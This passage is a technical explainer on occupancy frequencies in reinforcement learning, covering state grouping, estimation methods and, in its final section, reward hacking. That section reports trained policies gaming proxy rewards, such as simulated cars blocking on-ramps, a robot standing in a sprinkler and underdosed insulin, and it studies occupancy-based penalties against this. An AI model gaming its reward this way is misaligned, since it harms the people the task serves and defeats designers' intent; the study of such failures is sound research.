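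If the engineer calculates frequencies and values for individual states first and groups them only for the report, the grouping affects what the reader sees but not whether the numbers are right.

### Switching policies on entering a group

Switching impact extends naturally to a group, with the switch at the agent's first entry into any state in G:

impact(G) = Σ D_G(s) [V₀(s) − V₁(s)], summed over the states s in G

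Here D_G(s) is the expected discount at first entry into the group, counting only runs that enter at s. It comes from Lee's recurrence for the anterior occupancy L, except that the sum leaves out every state in G instead of a single state. As before, D_G(s) is then γL(s) for any state except the start, and a group that contains the start has an impact equal to the whole value difference.

The formula keeps the entry states separate because the loss depends on where the agent enters. For example, one group contains (1,0), (2,0) and (3,0), which is the bottom row without the start. Under π0, the agent can first enter this group at (1,0), by slipping right from the start, or at (2,0), by slipping down from (2,1). These entries contribute 0.0210 and 0.0068, which total 0.0277 when added before rounding.

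The impact of (1,0) alone was 0.0293, so adding two cells to the group reduced it. The reduction comes from runs in which the agent slips down from (2,1) to (2,0). If the group includes (2,0), π1 takes over there at once, and the agent doesn't waste steps walking back to (1,0) first. An engineer therefore can't assume that a larger region has a larger impact.

If G contains all four cells where the policies differ, the impact is the entire difference of 0.0284, because following π0 until the agent enters G and π1 afterwards is the same as following π1 from the beginning. Each entry state's contribution is its share in the split by first disagreement.

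Any group that includes every state where the policies differ gives this result, so it is a useful test of a program that calculates impacts. The impacts of smaller groups still don't add up to the whole difference, since the bottom row's 0.0277 and (2,1)'s 0.0083 together exceed it.

### Groups based on facts people recognise

A user can understand one of Khan and colleagues' scenarios without seeing the states in it, because the variables that define it have meaningful names. But someone has to choose those variables first.

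*TLdR* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2020) describes a program that looks for suitable facts automatically. These facts are called policy landmarks, and each one becomes true at some point in every run from the start to the goal. In the paper's example, an assistant plans a trip to a flight, and the policy has many branches for delays and other problems. The summary lists only a station, the airport shuttle station, the airport, the gate and boarding the plane, in that order. To find landmarks, the program turns the policy into a simpler planning problem in which facts stay true once they become true, then identifies the facts that every successful plan needs.

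In the grid, every run of the cautious policy passes through the landmarks (0,1), (0,2), (1,2) and (2,2) on its way to the goal, which shows that the policy always takes the upper route. For π1, the only landmark between the start and the goal is (2,2), even if one ignores the runs that end in the lava.

But landmarks are poorly suited to explaining why π1 has a lower value. A landmark has to occur in every successful run, so an occasional accident cannot be one. Sreedharan and colleagues also assume that the policy always reaches the goal eventually, which isn't true of π1. Groups for explaining a value difference should include outcomes that happen only sometimes, especially when they greatly reduce the value.

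### Groups based on similar behaviour

Another option is to group states that the policy treats alike. Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, begin with one group for each action. Their program then splits a group by the feature that most affects average value within it, such as whether the agent has a certain item. It stops when no feature's effect exceeds a chosen threshold. The result is a graph in which each node is a group and each arrow gives the probability of moving to another group.

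The grouping was tested on a manufacturing task in which making one item may use up others. The number of groups grew much more slowly than the number of states, which ranged from 32 to more than a billion. With transitions from only 10 per cent of the states, the program was still right more than 93 per cent of the time about whether a feature mattered.

The graph treats the groups as a Markov chain, which Topin and Veloso acknowledge is an approximation when outcomes are random. Its predictions of the agent's actions were consistently correct in the deterministic version of the task, but in the random versions they became gradually less accurate over longer horizons. The arrows also depend on which transitions the program receives. It can use transitions from training, after discarding those where the current policy would have acted differently, but the rest may still overrepresent states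 that earlier policies visited often. The graph therefore isn't a reliable guide to the current policy's occupancy frequencies.

States in which a policy behaves similarly can play different roles in the value difference, and coarser groups can make methods appear to agree by hiding the detail on which they disagree. In the grid, π0 moves left in (1,0), (2,0) and (2,1), and its values there are all between 0.81 and 0.85. Together, these cells account for 0.0277 of the difference with π0's advantages and the full 0.0284 with π1's. The two calculations disagree on individual cells but nearly agree on the group, because it includes the cells that each ranked first, (2,1) and (1,0).

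### Groups based on where the policy goes

In *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2023) argue that grouping states by action can leave a group's states scattered across the map. They instead group states that the policy is likely to travel between.

The program finds the most likely path between each pair of states and treats the states as closer together the more probable that path is. It then clusters the states, with an extra term that favours including a state in a group if many paths out of that group pass through it. From each group it selects a few of these exit states, spaced well apart, as intermediate goals.

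The program wasn't given the layout of an 11 by 11 grid with four connected rooms, but its four groups of states matched the rooms almost perfectly. The intermediate goals were the doors. Grouping the states by action split the rooms into scattered patches, which would be much harder to describe to a user.

Occupancy frequencies work well with groups like these because "spends longer in the lower left room" is easy to understand. But the method clusters states by movement and ignores reward, so one group could contain both a prize and a trap. The engineer would then need the within-group part of the two-part formula, or a separate group for the trap.

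Large tasks also restrict which states can be grouped. In a small version of Pac-Man, Luss and colleagues consider only states within eight moves of the current position. These groups can explain what the agent will probably do next, but not a value difference that arises later in the run.

Groupings made from one policy are difficult to use when comparing two, because a group must contain the same states under both policies for subtracting its frequencies to be meaningful. A simple solution is to group the states separately for each policy and keep two states together only if both groupings do. This preserves the distinctions in each grouping, but two groupings of four groups each could produce as many as 16 groups. An engineer could also cluster paths from both policies together, but one policy's behavior might dominate the result.

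### Regions of a continuous space

Many robots and vehicles have continuous states, such as position and speed, so there is no list of states to group. Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2025), in *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies*, divide the space into Voronoi regions. Each region has a reference point and contains every state closer to that point than to any other reference point. Within a region, a linear formula approximates the original policy. The program adds a region where the approximation is poor and merges neighbouring regions with similar formulas.

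In one test of the method, an agent has to cross a square to reach a goal while avoiding a pitfall in the middle. The original policy's mean return was 16.6, compared with 12.7 for the imitations, which often failed to avoid the pitfall. In Mountain Car, where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, the means were almost equal, at 93.48 for the original and 93.53 for the imitations. The abstract's claim that the imitations match or slightly outperform the original is therefore true of Mountain Car but not of the first task.

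To explain the original policy, the engineer should use only the regions and count the original policy's visits to them, because the imitation's visits describe a different policy. In the pitfall task, the two differ greatly.

The regions are also poorly chosen for explaining value there. In one of the imitations, at least two regions contain both safe ground and part of the pitfall, according to its published list of reference points. This creates the same problem as combining the lava with the goal, because you can't tell from visits to such a region how often the agent falls in. A better grouping would make the pitfall its own region, however the policy acts around it.

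Deproost and colleagues acknowledge that the borders are hard to interpret because each depends on the positions of neighbouring points. They suggest that a future version draw borders parallel to the axes instead. A region such as "speed above 0.04 and position left of the valley" would be easier to report, and an engineer could adjust its borders to match where rewards change.

### Groups chosen because the policies differ there

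Searching directly for the group that two policies visit most differently can select differences that hardly affect value. In the grid, the group of ordinary cells with the largest difference in visits consists of the seven that π0 visits more often, which are all except (2,0) and (3,0). π0, the cautious policy, makes 1.23 more visits to this group. A reader would learn that π0 is slower, which is a disadvantage, even though π0 has the higher value. The lava explains π0's lead, although arrivals there differ by only 0.026. It would be more useful to search for groups that account for large shares of the value difference.

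Estimating the frequencies from sampled runs creates a more serious danger. If an engineer uses the same runs to choose the groups and measure the difference, random variation can look like a real finding.

Suppose two policies are identical, and each run ends in one of 20 equally likely rooms. An engineer samples 100 runs from each policy, then groups together all the rooms where the first policy happened to finish more often. On average, about 24 more of the first policy's runs than the second's will end in that group, so the engineer would report a gap of about 24 percentage points between identical policies. In a fresh sample, the expected difference for the same group is zero.

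Dividing the states more finely makes this worse, because there are more groups to choose from and fewer runs in each. Mustakim and Lehnert describe a related trade-off in learning, where using more groups reduces the error from combining unlike states but leaves less data for each group.

The usual remedy is to choose the groups with one set of runs and measure the difference with another. The engineer can then swap the two sets, repeat the process and see whether similar groups appear. Groups defined in advance, such as "in the lava", don't need this precaution unless someone tries dozens of definitions and reports only the most striking one.

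## How are occupancy frequencies obtained when the states cannot be listed?

All the grid figures so far came from solving one equation per cell. That works because the grid has only nine ordinary cells and we know the probability of every move. Nobody can list every camera image a driving program might receive, or the chance that one follows another, so an engineer has to estimate the frequencies from sampled runs, from logged data or with a trained model, each of which introduces its own errors. The new grid figures below are again original calculations.

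### How far exact methods reach

The number of multiplications needed to solve the equations directly grows with the cube of the number of states, so a million states would take more than 10¹⁷. Lee's iteration needs far fewer when each state leads to only a few others. At γ = 0.99, its total error starts at 100 or less, and 1,146 passes are enough to reduce it to 0.001. With three possible successors per state, that is about 3.4 billion multiplications for a million states, which an ordinary computer can manage easily.

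Lee's program stops when no state's frequency changes by more than a chosen threshold, but the remaining error can be much larger than that threshold. If a pass updates all states together, the total error can be up to γ/(1 − γ) times the total change over all states in that pass, or 99 times at γ = 0.99. In a task with a million states, a threshold of 0.000001 allows a total change of 1 and therefore an error of up to 99. A safer rule is to stop when γ/(1 − γ) times the total change is small enough.

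The decision diagrams that Khan and colleagues used for course advising can handle far more states, but only if many states have identical values and someone has described the task with suitable variables. They are not useful for camera images.

Lee suggests two ways to extend his method beyond finite state spaces but tries neither. In the first, a person divides a continuous space into cells and samples runs over them. The second approximates the distribution of visits and extends it with importance sampling, which reweights data from one policy to represent another.

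In a continuous space, the frequency of a single state is usually zero, because the agent almost never returns to exactly the same position and speed. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines occupancy for sets of states, so states must be grouped. The paper also points out that occupancy gives the expected discounted sum of any function of the state and action, not only the reward. If the function is 1 inside a group and 0 outside it, that sum is the group's frequency. An engineer can therefore estimate a group's frequency with any program that estimates values, by replacing the reward with this function.

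### Counting visits in sampled runs

The simplest way to estimate an occupancy frequency is to run the policy many times. For each run, the engineer adds γᵗ whenever the agent arrives in the group at step t + 1, as in Lee's count. The average of these totals estimates the frequency, and their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs is the standard error. Each run, rather than each visit, counts as one observation because visits within a run are related. For example, an agent that gets stuck in (2,1) adds many visits at once.

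In 10,000 runs of the shortest-path policy π1, about 272 end in the lava. The expected estimate of the lava's frequency is 0.0258, with a standard error of about 0.0015, or 6 per cent of the frequency. This is close to 1/√272, so the precision depends mostly on the number of falls observed. With only 100 runs, there is a 6 per cent chance of observing no falls. The explanation would then omit the main reason π1 is worse than the cautious policy π0, and π1 would probably look better, because its runs that reach the goal have an average return of 0.895.

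Another way to sample is to choose one random time per run, with probability (1 − γ)γᵗ for step t, and record only the state at that time. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025) describe this method in *AutoQD* but prefer the discounted sum, because it has the same expectation and uses the whole run. In the grid, the random time usually falls after the run has ended, so 10,000 runs would record the lava only 2.6 times on average. Matching the precision of the discounted sum would take more than 100 times as many runs.

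When a task never ends, the engineer must cut each run short. Stopping after T steps omits at most γᵀ/(1 − γ) discounted visits. At γ = 0.99, this bound is 0.66 visits after 500 steps and 0.004 after 1,000.

### Comparing two policies with the same random numbers

If the two policies run separately, their errors add up. With 10,000 runs each, the standard error of the value difference is 0.0032, so the true difference of 0.0284 would be clear. With 100 runs each, the standard error is 0.032, which is larger than the difference. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the difference takes about 12,700 runs per policy. If the difference were ten times smaller, the same relative precision would take about 100 times as many runs, assuming returns varied as much.

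Giving both policies the same random numbers, here the same slips, can often reduce the error. The 79 per cent of pairs in which the policies never disagree then contribute a difference of exactly zero. The table is for 10,000 pairs, assuming independent slips after the two runs diverge.

| Quantity | True value | Standard error, separate slips | Standard error, shared slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in arrivals at the goal | 0.0142 | 0.0016 | 0.0015 |
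| Difference in arrivals in ordinary cells | 1.162 | 0.043 | 0.035 |
| Value difference | 0.0284 | 0.0032 | 0.0030 |

Sharing the slips reduces the number of runs needed by only 13 per cent, because most of the variation in the value difference comes from π1's falls into the lava, which can only happen after the runs have diverged.

Sharing random draws between the policies helps much more when most of the variation affects both equally. Suppose every run also started with a coin toss for a bonus of 0 or 1. Separate tosses for each policy would add enough noise to require nearly seven times as many runs as shared tosses.

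For the grid, a better plan uses the split by first disagreement. The engineer first runs the common part of the two policies 10,000 times to estimate how often they first disagree in (1,0) and in (2,1), then runs each policy 5,000 times from each of these cells. This gives a standard error of about 0.0015 for the value difference, less than half that of the separate runs, because no simulation time goes into the ends of runs that would be the same under both policies. The plan needs a simulator that can start in any state, and it offers no advantage if the policies differ in the start state.

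An engineer can estimate how far apart two policies' occupancy frequencies are without first choosing groups. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis compute many random features of the states and actions each policy visits, average them for each policy and measure the distance between the averages. They prove that this distance approximates the maximum mean discrepancy, a standard distance between the policies' occupancy frequencies. But to guarantee an error below 0.075 with 95 per cent confidence, one term of their bound alone requires about 3,800 independent samples per policy. The distance also ignores reward and doesn't show where the visits differ, so it can't divide a value difference into parts.

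### Learning a map of future visits

A program can also learn frequencies while the agent acts. The successor representation, which Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Difference Flows*, trace to a 1993 paper by Peter Dayan, stores the expected discounted visits from every state to every other state. Let M(s,x) be the expected number of visits to x in a run that starts in s. After the agent moves from s to s', the program updates the whole row for s:

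M(s,x) ← M(s,x) + α ([x = s] + γ M(s',x) − M(s,x))

Here α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. The row for the start state converges to the frequencies n(x) if the policy is fixed, the agent keeps visiting all the relevant states and α falls at a suitable rate. Multiplying a state's row by the rewards gives that state's value. Dividing n(s) by the entry M(s,s) gives the discount in the shorter formula for switching impact. But a task with a million states needs a table of a trillion entries, unless the engineer groups the columns or uses a neural network.

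Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, build such a map for explanations. Their program learns it alongside the Q-values, with one map H(s,a) for each state and action:

H(s,a) ← H(s,a) + α (1₍s,a₎ + γ H(s',a') − H(s,a))

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α (r + γ Q(s',a') − Q(s,a))

Here 1₍s,a₎ is a map with a 1 at (s,a) and 0 everywhere else, and a' is the action with the highest Q-value in s'. Multiplying every entry in the first update by its reward and adding the results gives the second update. So if both tables start at zero, the sum of visits multiplied by rewards equals the Q-value after every update, even before learning has finished.

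The proof assumes that the reward depends only on the current state and action. In the grid, the reward depends on where the agent lands, so the map would have to count arrivals to preserve the exact match. The guarantee also fails for deep networks, which start from random numbers, although Yau and colleagues found that their deep version still worked well in practice. Their printed formula for that version takes the next map from the current state, but it should use the next state, as the table version does.

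They also prove that Q-values alone don't always determine the expected visits. In their example, an agent can go up or down at the start, and either way it can then earn a final reward of 2. Both first moves therefore have a Q-value of 2, so the Q-values don't show which branch the agent will take. An engineer can still run the finished policy and count its visits.

Counting has another advantage for explaining a value difference. The map describes the future that the agent's Q-values imply, so errors in the Q-values produce matching errors in the map.

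### Using logged data from other policies

The engineer may be unable to run the new policy, for example because it would choose treatments for patients, and may have only a log of states, actions and rewards from earlier policies.

The traditional remedy is to weight each logged run by the probability that the new policy would choose all the run's actions, divided by the same probability for the old policy. Over long runs, these weights become extreme. Suppose the new policy always chooses one particular action in each state, and the old policy chose that action 90 per cent of the time. After 100 steps, only about one logged run in 38,000 still matches the new policy, and it receives a weight of about 38,000. Nachum, Chow and colleagues (2019) explain in *DualDICE* that the variance can grow exponentially with the length of the run.

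Their method weights individual state-action pairs instead. Let d_π(s,a) be the new policy's occupancy frequency for a pair, multiplied by 1 − γ so that the frequencies sum to 1, and let d_D(s,a) be the pair's share of the log. The program estimates the density ratio w = d_π/d_D. The policy's value is the average over the log of w times the reward, divided by 1 − γ. A group's occupancy frequency is the sum of the weights of its log entries, divided by the total number of log entries and by 1 − γ.

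The difficulty is to find w without any data from the new policy. Nachum and colleagues do this by searching for the function ν that minimises

½ E_D[(ν(s,a) − γ E ν(s',a'))²] − (1 − γ) E[ν(s₀,a₀)]

E_D is an average over the log, and the new policy chooses a' and a₀. If we treat the expression inside the round brackets, x(s,a), as a reward, then ν is the new policy's Q-value. A policy's value is the sum of frequency times reward over all state-action pairs, so the last term is the sum of d_π x. Each pair therefore contributes ½ d_D x² − d_π x, which is smallest when x = d_π/d_D, the ratio we want.

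Single transitions give a biased estimate of the square because the next state is random. To avoid this bias, the program trains a second function, which ends up equal to the ratio.

The method works even if the policies that produced the log are unknown, but the log must contain every state-action pair that the new policy uses, and the ratios must have a finite limit. A log of π0 in the grid does not meet the first condition, because it contains no moves right from (1,0), no moves up from (2,1) and no falls into the lava. Reweighting it therefore cannot produce π1's lava frequency.

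Nachum and colleagues tested how well the method estimates values. In a small taxi task, where they could solve the equations exactly, it performed about as well as an earlier ratio method. With neural networks, it gave good estimates on Cartpole, a task of balancing a pole on a cart, and on Reacher, a task of moving a robot arm. The earlier method did poorly on both and was too unstable to learn anything on Reacher.

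These results are encouraging for values but are weaker evidence that the frequencies are accurate, because errors in the frequencies can cancel out. In the grid, an estimate with one arrival too many in the ordinary cells and 0.01 too many at the goal would still give exactly the right value.

The theoretical guarantee is also weaker than for ordinary runs. Apart from errors due to the networks and their training, the bound on the mean squared error falls as 1/√N, where N is the number of logged transitions. Halving the typical error could therefore take 16 times as much data, whereas counting visits directly would take 4 times as many runs. The derivation needs γ below 1. *GenDICE* (2020) points out this restriction and introduces an estimator that also handles undiscounted tasks.

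*Occupancy-based Policy Gradient* (Huang and Jiang, 2024) uses a clipped occupancy from earlier research when the log covers only part of what the policy does. Clipping limits the policy's visits at each step to a fixed multiple of the visits in the data and does not carry the excess forward to later steps. This keeps the ratios finite, but the clipped occupancy describes only the part of the policy that the log covers well. With a log of π0, it would include π1's arrivals in (1,0) and (2,1) but nothing that happens after π1 acts there.

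Huang and Jiang use clipping to train a policy, where it may be acceptable because it discourages the program from relying on outcomes it has no data about. In an explanation, clipping would remove the lava, so an engineer should at least report how much of the total frequency it removed.

### Models that generate future states

When states are images or robot positions, a program can learn to generate future states instead of storing a number for each state. Janner, Mordatch and Levine (2020), in *Generative Temporal Difference Learning for Infinite-Horizon Prediction*, call such a program a γ-model. Given a state and an action, it returns one random future state, and it is more likely to return states that the policy visits more often or sooner. The proportion of samples that fall in a group of states, divided by 1 − γ, estimates how often the agent will arrive in that group.

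The training method follows from treating 1 − γ as the chance of stopping at each step:

1. Take a transition from s to s' from the data.
2. With probability 1 − γ, use s' as the example the model should generate.
3. Otherwise, ask the current model for a future state starting from s' and use that as the example.

Step 3 lets the program learn about long futures from single transitions, which may come from other policies. A γ-model needs only one prediction to look 100 steps ahead, as *Deep Generative Models for Decision-Making and Control* (2023) emphasises, whereas an ordinary model that predicts one step at a time needs 100.

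The drawback is that the model learns partly from its own mistakes. Janner and colleagues describe an unavoidable trade-off between errors that build up during training and errors that build up during use. According to Farebrother and colleagues, earlier methods struggled to make accurate predictions beyond 20 to 50 steps, which is less than the 100 steps that the process lasts on average at γ = 0.99.

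Farebrother and colleagues report accurate predictions at more than five times the horizon of earlier methods. They use flow matching, in which a network gradually moves random noise until it has the desired distribution. In the most developed version of their method, the network learns from the real next state with weight 1 − γ, and with weight γ it copies the movements that its previous version would make when predicting from that next state. Earlier versions of the method copied only the final samples. Farebrother and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to less noise in the training signal. *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models* (2026) also calls the choice of generative model critical for stability, because the model learns from its own predictions.

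Rare events remain a problem even with an accurate model. In the grid, only about one sample in 3,900 from a perfect model of π1 would be an arrival in the lava, because most samples fall after the run has ended. If the model's probability of generating lava were off by 0.0001, the estimated frequency would be off by 0.01, more than a third of the value difference. Such an error would barely change a score for how realistic the samples look.

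A model trained directly on later states in a log learns to predict the future under whatever mixture of policies produced the log. *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (2026) uses this simpler training and notes that real datasets come from several policies and contain runs cut short.

*Temporal Representations for Exploration* (Mohamed, Ji and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to tell real future states from randomly chosen ones. The network's score approximates the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of a future state after a given state and action divided by its probability overall. This works well for encouraging exploration, but the training data comes from a history of policies. Comparing π0 with π1 requires a separate model for each, trained with that policy's own choice of actions.

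### From errors in frequencies to errors in value

For any of these methods, one can limit the error in the value difference if one can limit the errors in the frequencies. Let e₀(s) and e₁(s) be the absolute errors for the two policies. Since value is frequency times reward,

error in the value difference ≤ Σₛ |R(s)| (e₀(s) + e₁(s))

In the grid, an error of 0.0284 in the lava's frequency would cancel the cautious policy's lead. Errors in the ordinary cells would have to add up to 2.84 to do the same, because each arrival there carries a penalty of only 0.01. So an engineer should put most of the effort into estimating the frequencies of states with large rewards or penalties, even if the agent rarely reaches them.

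The true frequencies are usually unknown, but given the transition probabilities, one can test how well an estimate fits the recurrence. Let δ be the absolute difference between the two sides of the recurrence, summed over all states. The total error in the frequencies is then at most δ/(1 − γ), because the recurrence passes on at most a fraction γ of the error at each step. If one uses the largest reward, 1, for every state, then at γ = 0.99 the two policies' values of δ must sum to less than 0.000284 to guarantee that π0 has the higher value. The actual error may well be much smaller than the bound.

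### Why a network's own values aren't enough

A deep Q-network can estimate the value of any state it receives. Using these estimates could avoid extra runs, but they are least reliable in the states where the comparisons in earlier sections need them. The split by decision needs π0's advantages in states that π1 visits, and switching impact needs π1's values in states that π0 visits. Each policy may have had little training in the states that the other visits.

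Lee and colleagues showed how large this problem can be with Amidar, an Atari game in which the player colours in the line segments of a maze while avoiding five enemies. They trained deep Q-networks on the normal game and built a copy that let them change individual details. They then started the agents in unfamiliar situations and compared the network's value estimate with the return the agent earned.

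Some of these situations came from human play, from other trained agents or from 10 or 20 random moves. Others could never occur in the normal game, for example because the researchers had removed an enemy, filled in a few line segments or moved the player. The network's estimates were much more accurate in ordinary play, but it always overestimated the value in the unfamiliar situations. The agents did worst after the researchers filled in segments or moved the player, when they often just stood still. The overestimates were largest where the agents earned the least reward, so a high value estimate is no evidence that the policy can handle a situation.

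Starting each training game with 50 random moves helped most. It nearly doubled the return from human starting positions and in the impossible situations, but didn't make the agents reliable everywhere. The experiments covered one game and one family of networks, so the size of the errors may differ with other games or networks.

The visit maps of Yau and colleagues show a similar problem in Blackjack. They trained one agent on a small, fixed set of recorded hands. Its map exaggerated the chance of going bust after drawing a card, and the agent stopped drawing too early. Counting what happened in actual hands would have revealed the mistake, but comparing the map with the Q-values would not, because they agreed with each other.

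The engineer can estimate π0's value in a state s that only π1 reaches by running π1 until it gets there and then switching to π0. The average return from s estimates V₀(s). If π1 makes one more move before the switch, the average return from s estimates that move's Q-value. Subtracting V₀(s) from it gives the advantage used in the split by decision.

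## Can occupancy frequencies show that a policy earns its reward in the wrong way?

Occupancy frequencies describe where a policy goes, and their definition doesn't involve rewards. An engineer can therefore multiply the same frequencies by any reward function, including one not used in training. This is useful when the training reward, often called a proxy, only approximates what the designer wants.

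A policy may then score well by behaving in ways the designer would reject, which researchers call reward hacking. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) defines it as a change of policy that raises the return under the training reward but lowers it under the intended reward. The grid figures below are again original calculations.

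### One set of visits, two rewards

Suppose the designer of the grid wants a penalty of 0.01 for each move into an ordinary cell but mistakenly trains with 0.04, the figure in Lee's text. The arrival counts of the two policies stay the same, so the engineer only has to redo the multiplication with 0.01.

| Cost of a move | Value of π0 | Value of π1 | Lead of π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (intended) | 0.8720 | 0.8436 | 0.0284 |
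| 0.04 (training) | 0.6800 | 0.6865 | −0.0065 |

The cautious policy π0 gains 0.0400 over the shortest-path policy π1 by reaching the goal more often and avoiding the lava, but it makes 1.162 more discounted moves in ordinary cells. If each move carries a penalty c, π0's lead is 0.0400 − 1.162c, which falls to zero when c is 0.0344. Above that penalty, π1 has the higher value, although neither policy's behaviour has changed.

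Changing from π0 to π1 raises the training return by 0.0065 and lowers the intended return by 0.0284, so it is reward hacking under the definition above. The split by reward shows that π1 gains 0.0465 in training return by making fewer moves, but only 0.0116 in intended return. Its losses at the goal and in the lava total 0.0400 under either reward, which is less than the training gain but more than the intended one.

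In general, the two rewards disagree about the change from π0 to π1 by

Σₛ [K₁(s) − K₀(s)] [R_train(s) − R_intended(s)]

where K₀ and K₁ are the policies' arrival counts. In the grid this is 1.162 × 0.03 = 0.0349. A state drops out of the sum if the rewards agree there or if both policies arrive there equally often. The engineer therefore needs the intended reward only for the remaining states.

Sometimes a rough idea of that reward is enough to tell which policy is better. If the designer knows only that the penalty per move should be between 0.01 and 0.03, π0 is better throughout that range, because its lead changes linearly with the penalty and is positive at both ends.

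The engineer should compare the totals, because potential-based shaping can change the shares of individual states without changing which policy is better. Applying a new reward to old frequencies also doesn't show what further training would produce. Gao's ranges, which ignore discounting, imply that some third policy beats both π0 and π1 when the penalty is 0.04.

### Why similar actions can lead to very different visits

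Comparing two policies' action probabilities can miss serious harm, though it is easier than comparing their visits. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a simulator in which a program doses diabetes patients with insulin. The training reward puts too much weight on the price of insulin. One policy is only somewhat more likely than a sensible one to give slightly less insulin, yet its patients' typical glucose levels end up far outside the healthy range.

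As a simpler case, suppose a machine is either working or permanently broken. One policy always chooses the safe action. Another chooses it 99 per cent of the time and otherwise chooses an action that breaks the machine. At γ = 0.99, the first policy makes 100 discounted visits to the working state, while the second makes 50.25 there and 49.75 to the broken state. A difference of one percentage point in how often the policies choose the safe action therefore moves almost half of the discounted visits to the broken state.

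There is a limit to how far the visits can move. Let α be the largest difference between the policies' action probabilities in any state, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences. *FR-LUX* (2025), a paper on portfolio management, contains a short proof:

1. One step with different actions changes the probabilities of the possible states by at most 2α in total.
2. These changes can build up, so after t steps the total is at most 2tα.
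3. Weighting each step by γᵗ and adding up gives a total difference in occupancy frequencies of at most 2γα/(1 − γ)².

At γ = 0.99 the limit is 19,800α. Two policies' frequencies can never differ by more than 200 in total, so the limit is uninformative once α exceeds about 0.01.

*Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Hybrid Action Spaces* (2026) obtains a bound of the same form from the recurrence for occupancy frequencies. *Absolute Policy Optimization* (2023) uses the average difference in actions instead of the largest. Writing D(s) for the difference in state s, the averaged version is

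Σₛ |n₁(s) − n₀(s)| ≤ [2γ/(1 − γ)] Σₛ n(s) D(s)

and n can be either policy's frequencies. For the machine, the second policy's frequencies give a limit of 99.5, which is exactly the true difference, so no smaller factor would work in general. In the grid the bound is far too loose. It allows a difference of 108 with π1's frequencies, but the actual total over the nine ordinary cells is 1.3.

No similar bound holds in the other direction, because policies can act differently and still visit every state equally often. This can happen in the grid at (0,1), between the left edge and the wall. Whether the agent pushes left or right there, it stays put eight times out of ten and otherwise slips up or down. Two policies that differ only in this choice have identical state frequencies, so a designer who objects to the agent hitting the wall needs counts of state-action pairs to tell them apart.

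Policies that visit states equally often can still differ greatly in value. In *Matching Multiple Experts*, Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026) construct a game in which two players receive the same rewards. An expert pair and a pair of imitators both spend a third of their time in each of three states. At γ = 0.99, however, the experts' value is about 67 and the imitators' is −100, because the rewards depend on the players' actions.

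### Penalising unfamiliar visits

Laidlaw and colleagues use occupancy frequencies to prevent reward hacking during training. They start with a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A training reward counts as a reasonable proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. They define reward hacking as training a policy on this proxy and getting less true reward than the base policy earns. The correlation requirement rules out trivial cases, such as training on the negative of the true reward.

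They found behaviour that fits this definition in five environments. In a traffic simulator, the true reward favours short commutes and the proxy reward is average speed. The self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps to a highway, so traffic on the highway sped up while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so comparing how often the learned policy and human drivers visit each state would reveal the blocked ramps. In a small grid, a robot that should water tomatoes earned proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appeared to be watered.

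Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much a new policy improves the true reward:

true improvement ≥ (1/r) [proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

Each improvement is over the reference policy and in units of that reward's standard deviation, and r is the correlation between the rewards. The chi-squared divergence χ² measures the difference in visits. With frequencies rescaled to sum to 1, it is

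χ² = Σ [d(s,a) − d_ref(s,a)]² / d_ref(s,a)

The training method maximises the proxy reward minus a multiple of √χ². Because χ² divides by the reference policy's frequency, the penalty is especially large for extra visits to states that policy rarely visits.

They also prove that almost no penalty based on action probabilities alone can guarantee an improvement. In their counterexample, the reference policy leaves a good state with probability 1 − γ at each step, and the new policy doubles that probability. At γ = 0.99, the probability rises from 1 to 2 per cent, which reduces the state's occupancy by a third. As γ approaches 1, the action penalty becomes too small to outweigh the new policy's gain in proxy reward.

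The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better. Both penalties use χ².

| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomato grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Trained on proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| Penalty on state-action visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
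| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

The visit penalty helped most with glucose, where the action penalty failed to improve on the reference policy. In the pandemic simulator, where the proxy omits the political cost of lockdowns, the visit penalty achieved only about 11 per cent of the improvement that training on the true reward did. In traffic, the action penalty was almost as good as the visit penalty, while a penalty on state visits alone reached only −2.18.

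These results are also somewhat optimistic, because each uses the penalty weight that gave the best true reward. Someone with only the proxy can't choose the weight that way. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also used the true reward to tune the visit penalties it used for comparison.

The theorem suggests a weight proportional to √(1 − r²), but a high correlation r can be misleading. Suppose a sign error makes the lava worth +1 in training. If the reference policy is the cautious π0, which never touches the lava, the faulty and correct rewards are identical wherever it goes. The correlation is then 1 and the suggested weight is zero, yet π1 scores 0.0232 higher than π0 under the faulty reward. The theorem still holds, because it covers only policies that stay within the reference policy's states and actions, and π1 does not. An engineer should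 therefore check for visits outside those states and actions before relying on the correlation.

Laidlaw and colleagues show that, for chatbots, penalising visits is usually equivalent to penalising actions. When a language model gives a single response to a prompt, that response can't affect any later states. They tested this kind of training with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The true reward was 16.37 for the reference policy, 9.16 after training without a penalty, 16.94 with a χ² penalty, and 16.81 with the usual KL penalty. KL is a measure of divergence that grows more slowly than χ² for unfamiliar responses.

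They expect visits and actions to give different results for language-model agents that hold long conversations or use tools, but their experiments don't include such agents.

### Unfamiliar visits can be good or bad

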